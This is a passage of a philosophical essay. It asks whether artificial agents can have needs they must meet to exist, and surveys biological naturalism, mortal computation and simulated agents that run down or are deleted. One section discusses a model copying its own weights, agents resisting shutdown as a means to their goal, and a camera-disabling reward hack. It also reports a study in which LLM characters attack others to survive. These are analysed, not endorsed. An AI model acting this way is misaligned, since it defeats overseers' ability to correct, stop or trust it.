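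He also warns against confusing a simulation with the real thing. A computer that forecasts rain does not get wet inside, and nothing starves when the simulated bacterium runs out of simulated sugar.

Many of the replies to Seth concern consciousness and don't address the claim about preferences. The blog *Meditations on Digital Minds* quotes several in its post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*. Matthias Michel objects that sponges, bacteria and yeast may be just as good at minimising free energy as conscious animals are. Fleming and Shea ask for evidence that the features on Seth's list are present only when consciousness is. These are fair demands to make of a theory of consciousness, but the claim that an organism's basic needs are part of what it is can apply to yeast whether or not yeast is conscious.

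Other critics doubt that only living things can have the features Seth describes, and this objection does bear on preferences. According to the same post, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a robot could be autopoietic and that desktop computers arguably already are. A desktop computer does maintain itself to some extent, for instance by running a fan to keep its processor from overheating. But the processor overheats only because it is running, so switching the computer off removes the danger, whereas stopping a cell's metabolism endangers the cell. A robot that rebuilt its own decaying parts would be a much better example, and Seth's argument doesn't show that such a robot is impossible to build.

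Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, turns this into a dilemma. If Seth names a definite property, such as self-maintenance, engineers may soon build it into something that nobody would otherwise call alive. If he keeps switching to properties that machines still lack, his position only tracks what machines cannot yet do. Kleiner instead defines biological naturalism as the claim that no single formal description fits all conscious organisms. To the extent that making something requires a formal description of it, people could then never make a conscious thing. But people can produce some living things without such a description, as brewers did when they grew yeast for thousands of years before anyone could describe it.

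The dilemma is less of a threat to the claim about preferences. Defenders of the claim can accept the first option and say that a machine which really had to rebuild itself to keep existing would have constitutive needs, whatever it was made of. Biologists have made a partial example in xenobots, small moving assemblies of frog cells that behave very differently from the same cells in a frog. People designed the assemblies but not the cells, and the assemblies die if their metabolism fails. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that we can set convincing limits on what consciousness might be made of. The distinction between systems that must act to last and those that needn't is therefore different from the distinction between natural and artificial things.

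Schwitzgebel's essay *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* points to another difference between the two debates. Some biological naturalists think computers will never match what conscious animals can do, and they have to name the ability and show that computers can't have it. Others think a computer could behave just like a frog and still not be conscious, because it has the wrong fine structure. They have to explain why a difference with no visible effect on behaviour matters so much. It is easier to check whether a system needs what it seeks. A dog going to its bowl and a robot going to its charger may behave alike, but if neither gets there for a month, the dog will die, while the robot will work again once it is charged.

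### Software that dies with its hardware

In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues that real motivation requires a particular kind of hardware. A digital computer's circuits force each tiny element to count as a 0 or a 1 and filter out random fluctuations as noise. Kiefer thinks organisms use such fluctuations, so that the physics of the body directly carries out its thinking. He adopts Geoffrey Hinton's term "mortal computation" for processing in which the software is lost when the hardware fails.

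Kiefer's model for life is a fire. The builder starts with a spark and kindling, then adds small sticks and finally logs, each stage producing the heat the next one needs. The builder only arranges the materials, and once lit, the fire keeps itself going. Kiefer grants that a fire cannot arrange its own fuel and that bigger fires are not more interesting. He describes living things as "higher-order fire", in which the burning also builds structures that sustain further burning.

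This explains why a flame seems more alive than a pebble. But mortal software need not be precarious. Suppose engineers train a network that depends on the physical quirks of one analogue chip, so nobody can copy it to another. The network is mortal in Hinton's sense, because crushing the chip would destroy everything it learned, but it doesn't have to do anything to survive. The chip may well still work after a year in a drawer.

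### Organisms that pause

Some living things can also persist while inactive. Tardigrades are tiny animals, many of which live in moss. When the moss dries out, they curl up, lose nearly all their water and almost stop metabolising. They can stay like this for years and revive when they get wet. Clinics freeze human embryos in liquid nitrogen, and some embryos stored for about 30 years have grown into healthy children. If precariousness means that a thing decays whenever its activity stops, a dried tardigrade and a frozen embryo are no more precarious than a thermostat.

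A defender can point out that the tardigrade has to prepare for its pause. It must dry slowly enough to rearrange its body first, and it dies if it dries too fast. The same answer works for bacterial spores but not for the embryo, which makes no preparations. Instead, embryologists replace much of its water with protective chemicals and lower it into the tank. Freezing the embryo is roughly like setting the decay rate of the robot's habit to zero.

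A frozen embryo in a tank, much like a language model on a disk, keeps its structure without any activity of its own as long as people maintain the equipment. In March 2018 a storage tank at a fertility clinic in Ohio warmed up over a weekend, and the clinic lost more than 4,000 eggs and embryos.

The two cases differ once the pause ends. A warmed embryo has to keep metabolising or die, but an operator can halt a language model halfway through a sentence and start it again a year later. So it is better to ask what happens to a system that stops *under the conditions in which it normally works*. A wet tardigrade, a warm embryo and a feeding bacterium all decay, while the thermostat, the control centre and the language model only pause.

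Even that test has borderline cases. Surgeons who repair the aorta sometimes cool the patient to about 18°C and stop the circulation for half an hour. Most computers, meanwhile, hold their working memory as tiny electric charges that leak away, so circuits rewrite them many times a second. If the power fails, a half-written reply disappears. But the program doesn't build or repair the circuits that preserve the reply, and an operator could have saved everything to a disk beforehand.

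These cases also require a change to the claim itself. If a constitutive preference is one that a thing must meet to exist, then a dried tardigrade has no constitutive need for oxygen, because it exists for years without any. It does need oxygen to live actively. The defensible version of the claim is about the conditions for living, which a thing need not meet while it exists without living.

Patients on life support test the requirement that a system keep itself going through its own activity. Someone who can't breathe unaided may depend on a ventilator for months. If the requirement meant that an organism had to secure everything it needs by itself, this patient would fail it, and so would every newborn baby. Yet the patient herself needs oxygen as much as anyone does. The ventilator delivers it to cells that are still repairing themselves, and without those repairs oxygen would not keep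 her alive. The requirement makes sense only if "its own activity" means this repair. Other people and machines can supply what the repair uses.

When a patient's whole brain has died, a ventilator can sometimes keep the rest of the body going for weeks or longer. Cells still metabolise and wounds can heal. On Nave's account, much of the organism's rebuilding continues, but the agent Hohwy describes, which predicts and acts through its nervous system, is gone. The body still has needs, but it is hard to say that anyone has a preference for meeting them.

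### Kept because it is useful

Companies store and run language models because customers pay for useful answers, and a company might delete a model whose answers got worse. One could therefore argue that a model does sustain itself by giving useful answers, as a bacterium does by finding sugar.

This is doubtful because a company can keep a model that nobody uses. The model's dependence on other people's decisions isn't the reason for doubt, since whether a newborn eats also depends entirely on its parents. The parents can decide whether to feed the baby, but they can't make it stay well without milk.

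Suppose a company reviews its stored models every year and keeps 90 per cent of the useful ones and 20 per cent of the others. If it starts with 1,000 of each, about 729 useful models and 8 others will be left after three years. An observer might conclude that a model has to be useful to survive. The company could remove that requirement without changing any model, by deciding to keep them all for historical interest, whereas a bacterium would itself have to change to stop needing energy.

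A dairy cow must eat to live, and on most farms she must also give enough milk, since farmers slaughter cows whose yield falls too low. At an animal sanctuary she can stop giving milk and live for many more years, but she still has to eat. Her need for food is constitutive, while her need to give milk comes from the farmer's finances, even though failing to meet it can kill her. All of a language model's reasons to be useful are like the need to give milk.

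Disks wear out, however, so a model lasts for several decades only if someone keeps copying it, and people are more likely to copy a useful one. Similarly, a fine Stradivarius has lasted for 300 years partly because it sounds good enough that generations of repairers have replaced its worn parts. But the violin doesn't do the repairing, and few people would say that it prefers to be played.

### Trying to last and needing to act

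A model with access to other computers might copy its own weights to a new disk. Its activity would then help it last, and we might naturally say that it was trying to preserve itself. Simple programs called worms have copied themselves from machine to machine for decades, and some resist removal. But a worm can behave as though its existence were at stake when it isn't. A worm on a disconnected disk doesn't have to spread to survive, and a programmer could remove the instruction to spread without changing the rest of the code.

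An agent can resist being switched off without an instruction of this kind. If it is given a long task, it can't finish once it stops running, so staying on is a means to its goal. Nick Bostrom and others have argued that almost any goal would give a sufficiently capable agent this reason to stay on. The preference for staying on would then come from the goal it was given, and would end when the task was done.

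For this reason, lasting without effort is poor evidence that a system will be harmless. Kiefer suggests that present AI lacks the motivational structure of living things, and that this makes it less likely to become a successful schemer. He may be right that something is missing, but one of his own examples is a cleaning robot that switches off its camera because its score depends on seeing no mess. The robot needs nothing in order to exist, and it still defeats its designer's purpose. To predict what a system will do, we have to know its goals and abilities, and we can infer little about either from its rate of decay.

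The reverse case is common among living things. A patient in a coma depends on her metabolism every minute but isn't trying to do anything. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, a reply to Seth, Godfrey-Smith (2025) points out that healthy animals also do a great deal that doesn't help them last. He agrees that consciousness may depend on biology but thinks the free energy principle is the wrong way to develop the idea.

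Godfrey-Smith's example is the male funnel-web spider, which spends almost all its life in a den, catching prey that comes past. It can live this way for decades, but no female will ever come to the den, so to mate it has to go out and face the uncertainties outside. Seth had answered the dark-room objection by saying that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping anything the same, and that a male that never leaves its den succeeds at staying stable but fails in Darwinian terms because it leaves no offspring.

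Corals are another example. Many release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, and fertilisation depends on neighbouring corals doing so at the same time. A coral that times its release well will neither sense anything different afterwards nor live any longer than one that times it badly.

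## 2022 to 2026: Experiments with artificial agents that can run down or be eliminated

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with soft bodies that could tear or wear out. Sensors throughout the material would detect damage, and the robot would have to look after itself much as an animal does. Man and Damasio hoped that such a machine would have goals of its own as well as the ones its designers gave it. Researchers have since built many agents that are supposed to have something at stake, but most of them are computer simulations rather than physical robots.

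In Man's own later work, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), simulated agents receive a reward for bringing an internal variable closer to a set point. Yoshida and Man call an agent vulnerable if looking after itself gets harder as it deteriorates, as when hunger leaves an animal too weak to search for food. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes the variable as energy, which the agents can share. The episode ends if the energy fails.

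In this literature, "death" covers three outcomes. An episode may end and restart with the agent fully restored. A program may delete a controller, the part of an agent that chooses its actions. Or a body may decay, as a starving cell does.

### Simulated hunger and thirst

In *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework*, Imran Khan and Robert Lowe gave an active inference agent two needs, energy and company. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that falls by 0.03 at every step. The agent gets a hunger signal when its energy is below a set point of 0.7 and a loneliness signal when its company is too low, and it prefers to get neither. It can eat, which raises its energy by 0.4 if food is present, or play with a friend. It can also explore, which guarantees that food and a friend will both appear at the next step. The agent dies if its energy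 reaches zero, but not if its company does.

Khan and Lowe compared four versions of their agent, running each version ten times for 300 steps. Some versions could learn how their actions affected their condition. Some had a simulated stress hormone that responded to surprising sensations and indecision, and moved the set point for energy.

| Version | Share of the run survived | Eat | Play | Explore |
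|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning, no hormone | 41% | 13% | 87% | 0% |
| Learning only | 68% | 32% | 33% | 35% |
| Hormone only | 89% | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| Learning and hormone | 96% | 35% | 32% | 33% |

The simplest agent played for most of its short life, although only hunger could kill it. With the hormone alone, the set point rose to about 0.81, so the hunger signal came three or four steps sooner, which gave the agent more time to find food.

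The agent's preference therefore changed while the fatal limit stayed at zero. The agent had a preference only about the hunger signal, not about reaching zero. Khan and Lowe also chose which of the two needs was fatal. They could have built an agent that died of loneliness, with the same model of the world and the same three actions.

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, and his collaborators have developed an agent with three needs. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) contrast it with language models, whose false answers do not affect their survival. If their agent makes a wrong inference about meeting its needs, they write, "it moves toward its own oblivion", which they think it may register as distress. Their case study examines how to tell whether the agent is conscious and reports no survival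 figures, but two related papers show what oblivion means for agents of this kind.

In *Sophisticated Learning*, Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023) tested an early version on a ten-by-ten grid with food, water and a place to sleep, whose positions changed with hidden seasons. A trial ended if the agent went 22 steps without food, 20 without water or 25 without sleep. The agent kept what it had learned for the next trial. In the early trials, the agent survived 8.2 per cent longer with a new planning method than with an older form of active inference, and 35 per cent longer than with a rival method from reinforcement learning.

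Hodson and colleagues chose the limits "heuristically". They wanted different resources to run out at different rates, as they do in animals, and to stop the agent from sitting still until the right season arrived. These are good reasons for designing a test this way, but they have little to do with what the agent needs. An animal that dies of thirst also cannot learn from its death.

The October 2026 version replaced sleep with oxygen. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* by Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), drinking relieves thirst but puts the agent under water, where its oxygen falls by two levels a step. On land, its oxygen recovers by one level a step. The agent dies if any of the three needs crosses its limit. Grimbly and colleagues compared two ways of responding to an urgent need. The first makes the body's signal about that need more reliable and its other signals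 less reliable. The second strengthens the agent's preference for food or water.

An agent with neither response survived 56 per cent of a 120-step episode on average. More reliable signals alone raised this to 83 per cent, stronger preferences alone to 67 per cent, and both together to 94 per cent. With only 11 grid layouts, the uncertainty about the effect of stronger preferences alone was wide enough to include no benefit. On 72 further layouts, stronger preferences improved survival by eight percentage points on average, but not on the 24 hardest, where Grimbly and colleagues had expected them to help.

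The experiment's design is more informative about constitutive preference than its scores are. The fatal limits are in the simulated body, and the preferences are a separate list of numbers in the agent's planner. Grimbly and colleagues could therefore change how the preferences responded to need without changing any limit. No square on the grid supplies oxygen, so their method could not target it directly, yet lack of oxygen was as fatal as lack of food. The need did not depend on the preference, just as patients who have lost their sense of thirst still need water.

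Solms and colleagues also predict that the agent will return to a place whose signals used to accompany food and no longer do, until its growing hunger outweighs the false signals. Zebrafish similarly return to a place where they have received cocaine, which does not feed them. If the prediction is correct, the agent will for a time prefer something that is starving it. This preference would make the agent more like an animal, but would also work against its existence.

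### Episodes that start again

*Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (Hashash, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), which Friston co-authored, applies the vocabulary of survival to robots and self-driving cars. It calls survival the universal objective of intelligent agents and treats tasks such as driving and walking as subordinate to it. Survival here means staying in a nonequilibrium steady state.

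One experiment tested the idea on a simulated car approaching a crossing. During 6,000 training episodes, the car met pedestrians only when its light was red. In the test, a pedestrian stepped out while the car's light was green. A car trained by ordinary reinforcement learning got through safely in 3 per cent of episodes, and one using a Bayesian version did so in 5 per cent. The car using active inference detected the unexpected event, stopped until the pedestrian had gone, and got through safely every time.

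This is good evidence that a surprised driver should stop and think, but weak evidence about survival, because a real collision would endanger the pedestrian rather than the driver. Hashash and colleagues set a 25-point penalty for hitting the pedestrian, which also ended the episode, and the next episode began with an undamaged car.

Chen and Chen tested what difference it makes to reset a simulated agent's body. The agent has a state of health and an estimate of its remaining useful life, and it learns which ways of speaking make a partner more willing to protect it. In one condition damage to the body lasts, while in another the program resets the body. The agent's words influenced the partner in both conditions, but they affected how long the agent could keep going only when the damage lasted.

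That is a careful demonstration that restarting an agent leaves it with nothing at stake. For similar reasons, Chen and Chen argue that a robot called Reachy, whose hunger and thirst can run out without reducing what it can do, is not fully precarious. Their own agent is still less mortal than it sounds, because they saved its state and continued it from that point in several different ways to compare the conditions.

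### Controllers that the program deletes

Some experiments do eliminate the agent. In *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a controller, a very small program with 20 adjustable numbers, moves a simulated body around a dish. Each controller has a clock that runs 20 times more slowly near food. When the clock runs out, a mutated copy of one of the surviving controllers replaces that controller in the same body, which keeps its position and speed. No controller can sense its clock, and none receives a reward or an instruction to find food.

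A controller that spends nine-tenths of its time near food lasts about seven times as long as one that never goes there, so it has more chances to be copied.

To Shkolnikov's surprise, the first successful controllers did not use their sensors. A rough guidance signal already brought the body close to the food, and the controllers pushed backwards at a steady rate, which held it just inside the feeding area. He then made the guidance out of date, so that a steady push was no longer enough. The share of time spent near food rose from 3.4 per cent in the first population to 68, 74 and 86 per cent in three repeats. The best constant push reached 40.5 per cent, and a controller he wrote by hand achieved 67.4 per cent.

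Shkolnikov next swapped left and right in the food sensor. Populations that had stopped mutating steered away from the food and spent less than 1 per cent of their time near it. Those that were still mutating recovered and beat the best constant push in all three repeats. In another test, he moved the food to a different source. The mutating populations spent between 54 and 80 per cent of their time near the new source, compared with 17 to 43 per cent for those that had stopped mutating.

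These controllers come closer to having a constitutive need than a thermostat does, because a controller that steers towards food keeps itself running. But the body was never in danger, and Shkolnikov concedes that persistence is a fitness criterion for the population. He does not claim to have shown self-preservation by any individual controller.

Deletion also differs from decay because it happens only when the program carries it out. A line of code replaces a controller's 20 numbers, and Shkolnikov could save them by leaving that line out. A starving cell falls apart unless something actively prevents it.

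Language models can also play characters that a program can delete. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed such characters on a grid where moving used two units of energy and staying put used one. The program removed any character whose energy reached zero. The instructions did not tell the models to survive.

In the harshest test, two characters had 20 units of energy each and nothing to eat. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attacked the other character in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in only 16.7 per cent when the instructions called the situation a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. In another test, the models were told to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it led through deadly poison. GPT-4.1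 always obeyed on both paths. The percentages are all exact or near multiples of a sixth, which suggests that there were very few trials.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on large amounts of text gives models habits that favour survival. This is plausible because people write a great deal about staying alive. But GPT-4o behaved differently when the situation was called a game, even though its character could lose just as much, so the attacks seem to have depended on how the instructions described the danger. When the program removes a character, the weights of the model that was playing it do not change.

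In other projects, language models use up a limited resource as they run. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents use energy whenever they produce text. An agent that runs out stops, but it can resume if other agents give it energy. *OpenLife* (2026) ran six agents in the open world on an energy budget and counted running out as "operational death", although people set up the agents' accounts and repaired their failures. It describes the agents' metabolism as "budget logic" rather than a process, which seems right.

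*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent that runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The ledger's rules deduct a payment from the agent's account every cycle and prevent the next cycle from running if too little is left. The agent cannot withhold the payment, just as an animal cannot decide to stop using energy. In tests of 24 and 168 cycles, though, the agent earned no money, so it did nothing to keep itself going.

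### Living cells that play a game

In 2022, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues at the company Cortical Labs in Melbourne and several universities connected living cells, which do decay, to a simplified version of the video game Pong. They grew human and mouse neurons on arrays of electrodes (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). Each array held about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, a later paper on the ethics of the work. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to one region of the culture, and activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down.

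The researchers, who included Friston, used the free energy principle to design the feedback. If neurons act to make their input more predictable, they should learn to avoid whatever brings unpredictable input. After a hit, the cells received a brief, regular pulse. After a miss, they received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

The first main experiment had 399 sessions, including controls. Both the human and the mouse cultures kept the ball in play for longer in the last 15 minutes of a session than in the first five. Arrays without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a paddle driven by random noise did not improve. The human cells began worse than most of the controls and ended slightly better than the mouse cells.

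In a second experiment of 486 sessions, Kagan and colleagues varied what followed a miss. Cultures that received unpredictable stimulation improved significantly within a session. Those that received four seconds of silence did not, although by the end they did better than cultures for which the ball bounced and play went on. The silence condition is awkward for the theory because silence should be about as predictable as a dark room, yet it left the cells' activity more disordered than the random stimulation did. Kagan and colleagues note that disorder in the cells need not match disorder in the stimulus. The experiment is strong evidence that cultures need feedback to learn, but less clear evidence that they learn in order to reduce free energy.

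*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) followed this up by simulating the cultures. It distinguishes reactive behaviour, behaviour it calls sentient, and intentional behaviour, in which an agent plans towards a preferred end state. It then demonstrates intentional behaviour on a grid and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with stacked discs.

The neurons had real needs, since such cultures can last for months in a nutrient solution but would die without it. But Kagan and colleagues used only electrical stimulation as feedback, so playing well did nothing to keep the cells alive. If engineers instead released glucose only after a hit, the cells would have to play to survive, but only because people had imposed that condition, as a farmer does by keeping a dairy cow only while it gives milk.

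### Who set the limits

The obvious objection to the simulated agents is that a designer chose what would kill them. Solms and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection, that their agent's behaviour only reflects what they programmed. They answer that natural selection programmed people too, and that it is unreasonable to ask for behaviour with no such origin. They also disagree with Seth about how much being alive matters. In their view, any suitable material could carry out active inference and self-regulation, so what matters is how a system is organised rather than what it is made of.

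The first part of this reply is right. Nobody chooses the body temperature at which they will die, and it would make no difference to a person if an engineer had chosen it. But the objection is better put as a point about what else would have to change with the limit. Hodson and colleagues could have raised the thirst limit from 20 steps to 40 by editing one number, and the agent would have planned and learned by the same method, whereas a rat would need different kidneys to last twice as long without water.

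*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) varies how much food each character uses up per turn, from two units to seven, to see how pressure affects cooperation. In the *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), a number called λ sets how much weight a machine's own condition has relative to its task. If the designer sets λ to zero, the machine's condition no longer counts. Yoshida and Man write that the parameters of self-regulation are "not arbitrarily defined" because an agent's viability depends on them. An animal's viability does depend on them, but in most of these simulations that is true of an agent only because a rule ends the episode.

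Yoshida and Man's idea of vulnerability suggests a better approach. Suppose a robot uses 10 units of energy a day and gathers a fifth of whatever it has stored, because a fuller battery lets it travel further. With 60 units it gathers 12 and gains 2. With 40 it gathers 8 and loses 2. Below 50 units, it loses more each day until it runs out. This threshold results from how the robot travels and gathers, not from a number a designer entered, so moving it would mean changing the robot's behavior. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) proposes agents that can suffer permanent damage to their ability to act or learn, which would tie the limits to the rest of the agent in a similar way.

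The objection is much weaker against such a robot, but a flat battery would still only pause it. The robot would need energy as a cell does only if it used that energy to repair parts that would otherwise fail.

A critic can make this point without appealing to what the agent is made of. In the agent that Solms and colleagues describe, one part of the program keeps track of the body and the world, and another part infers and plans. The two parts exchange only observations and actions. The planner and the simulated body do not build or repair each other. Without a rule ending the episode, the planner could keep working at any level of thirst. Even if only organisation matters, the agent lacks the kind that makes a cell precarious. Solms and colleagues cite Friston's simulated soup as proof that engineers can produce autopoiesis artificially, but the cluster in that simulation made none of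 its own particles.

A simulated network whose parts rebuilt one another would be a harder case, and Chen and Chen already count models of autopoiesis as precarious. Being able to save a copy of the network would not by itself disqualify it, since a clinic can freeze an embryo. The builders and their critics would have to settle whether anything decays when the simulated parts fail, or whether the computer is only lowering some numbers as its program requires. They do not have to settle this for the agents of Khan and Lowe, Solms and Shkolnikov, because the parts of those agents do not rebuild one another even in simulation.
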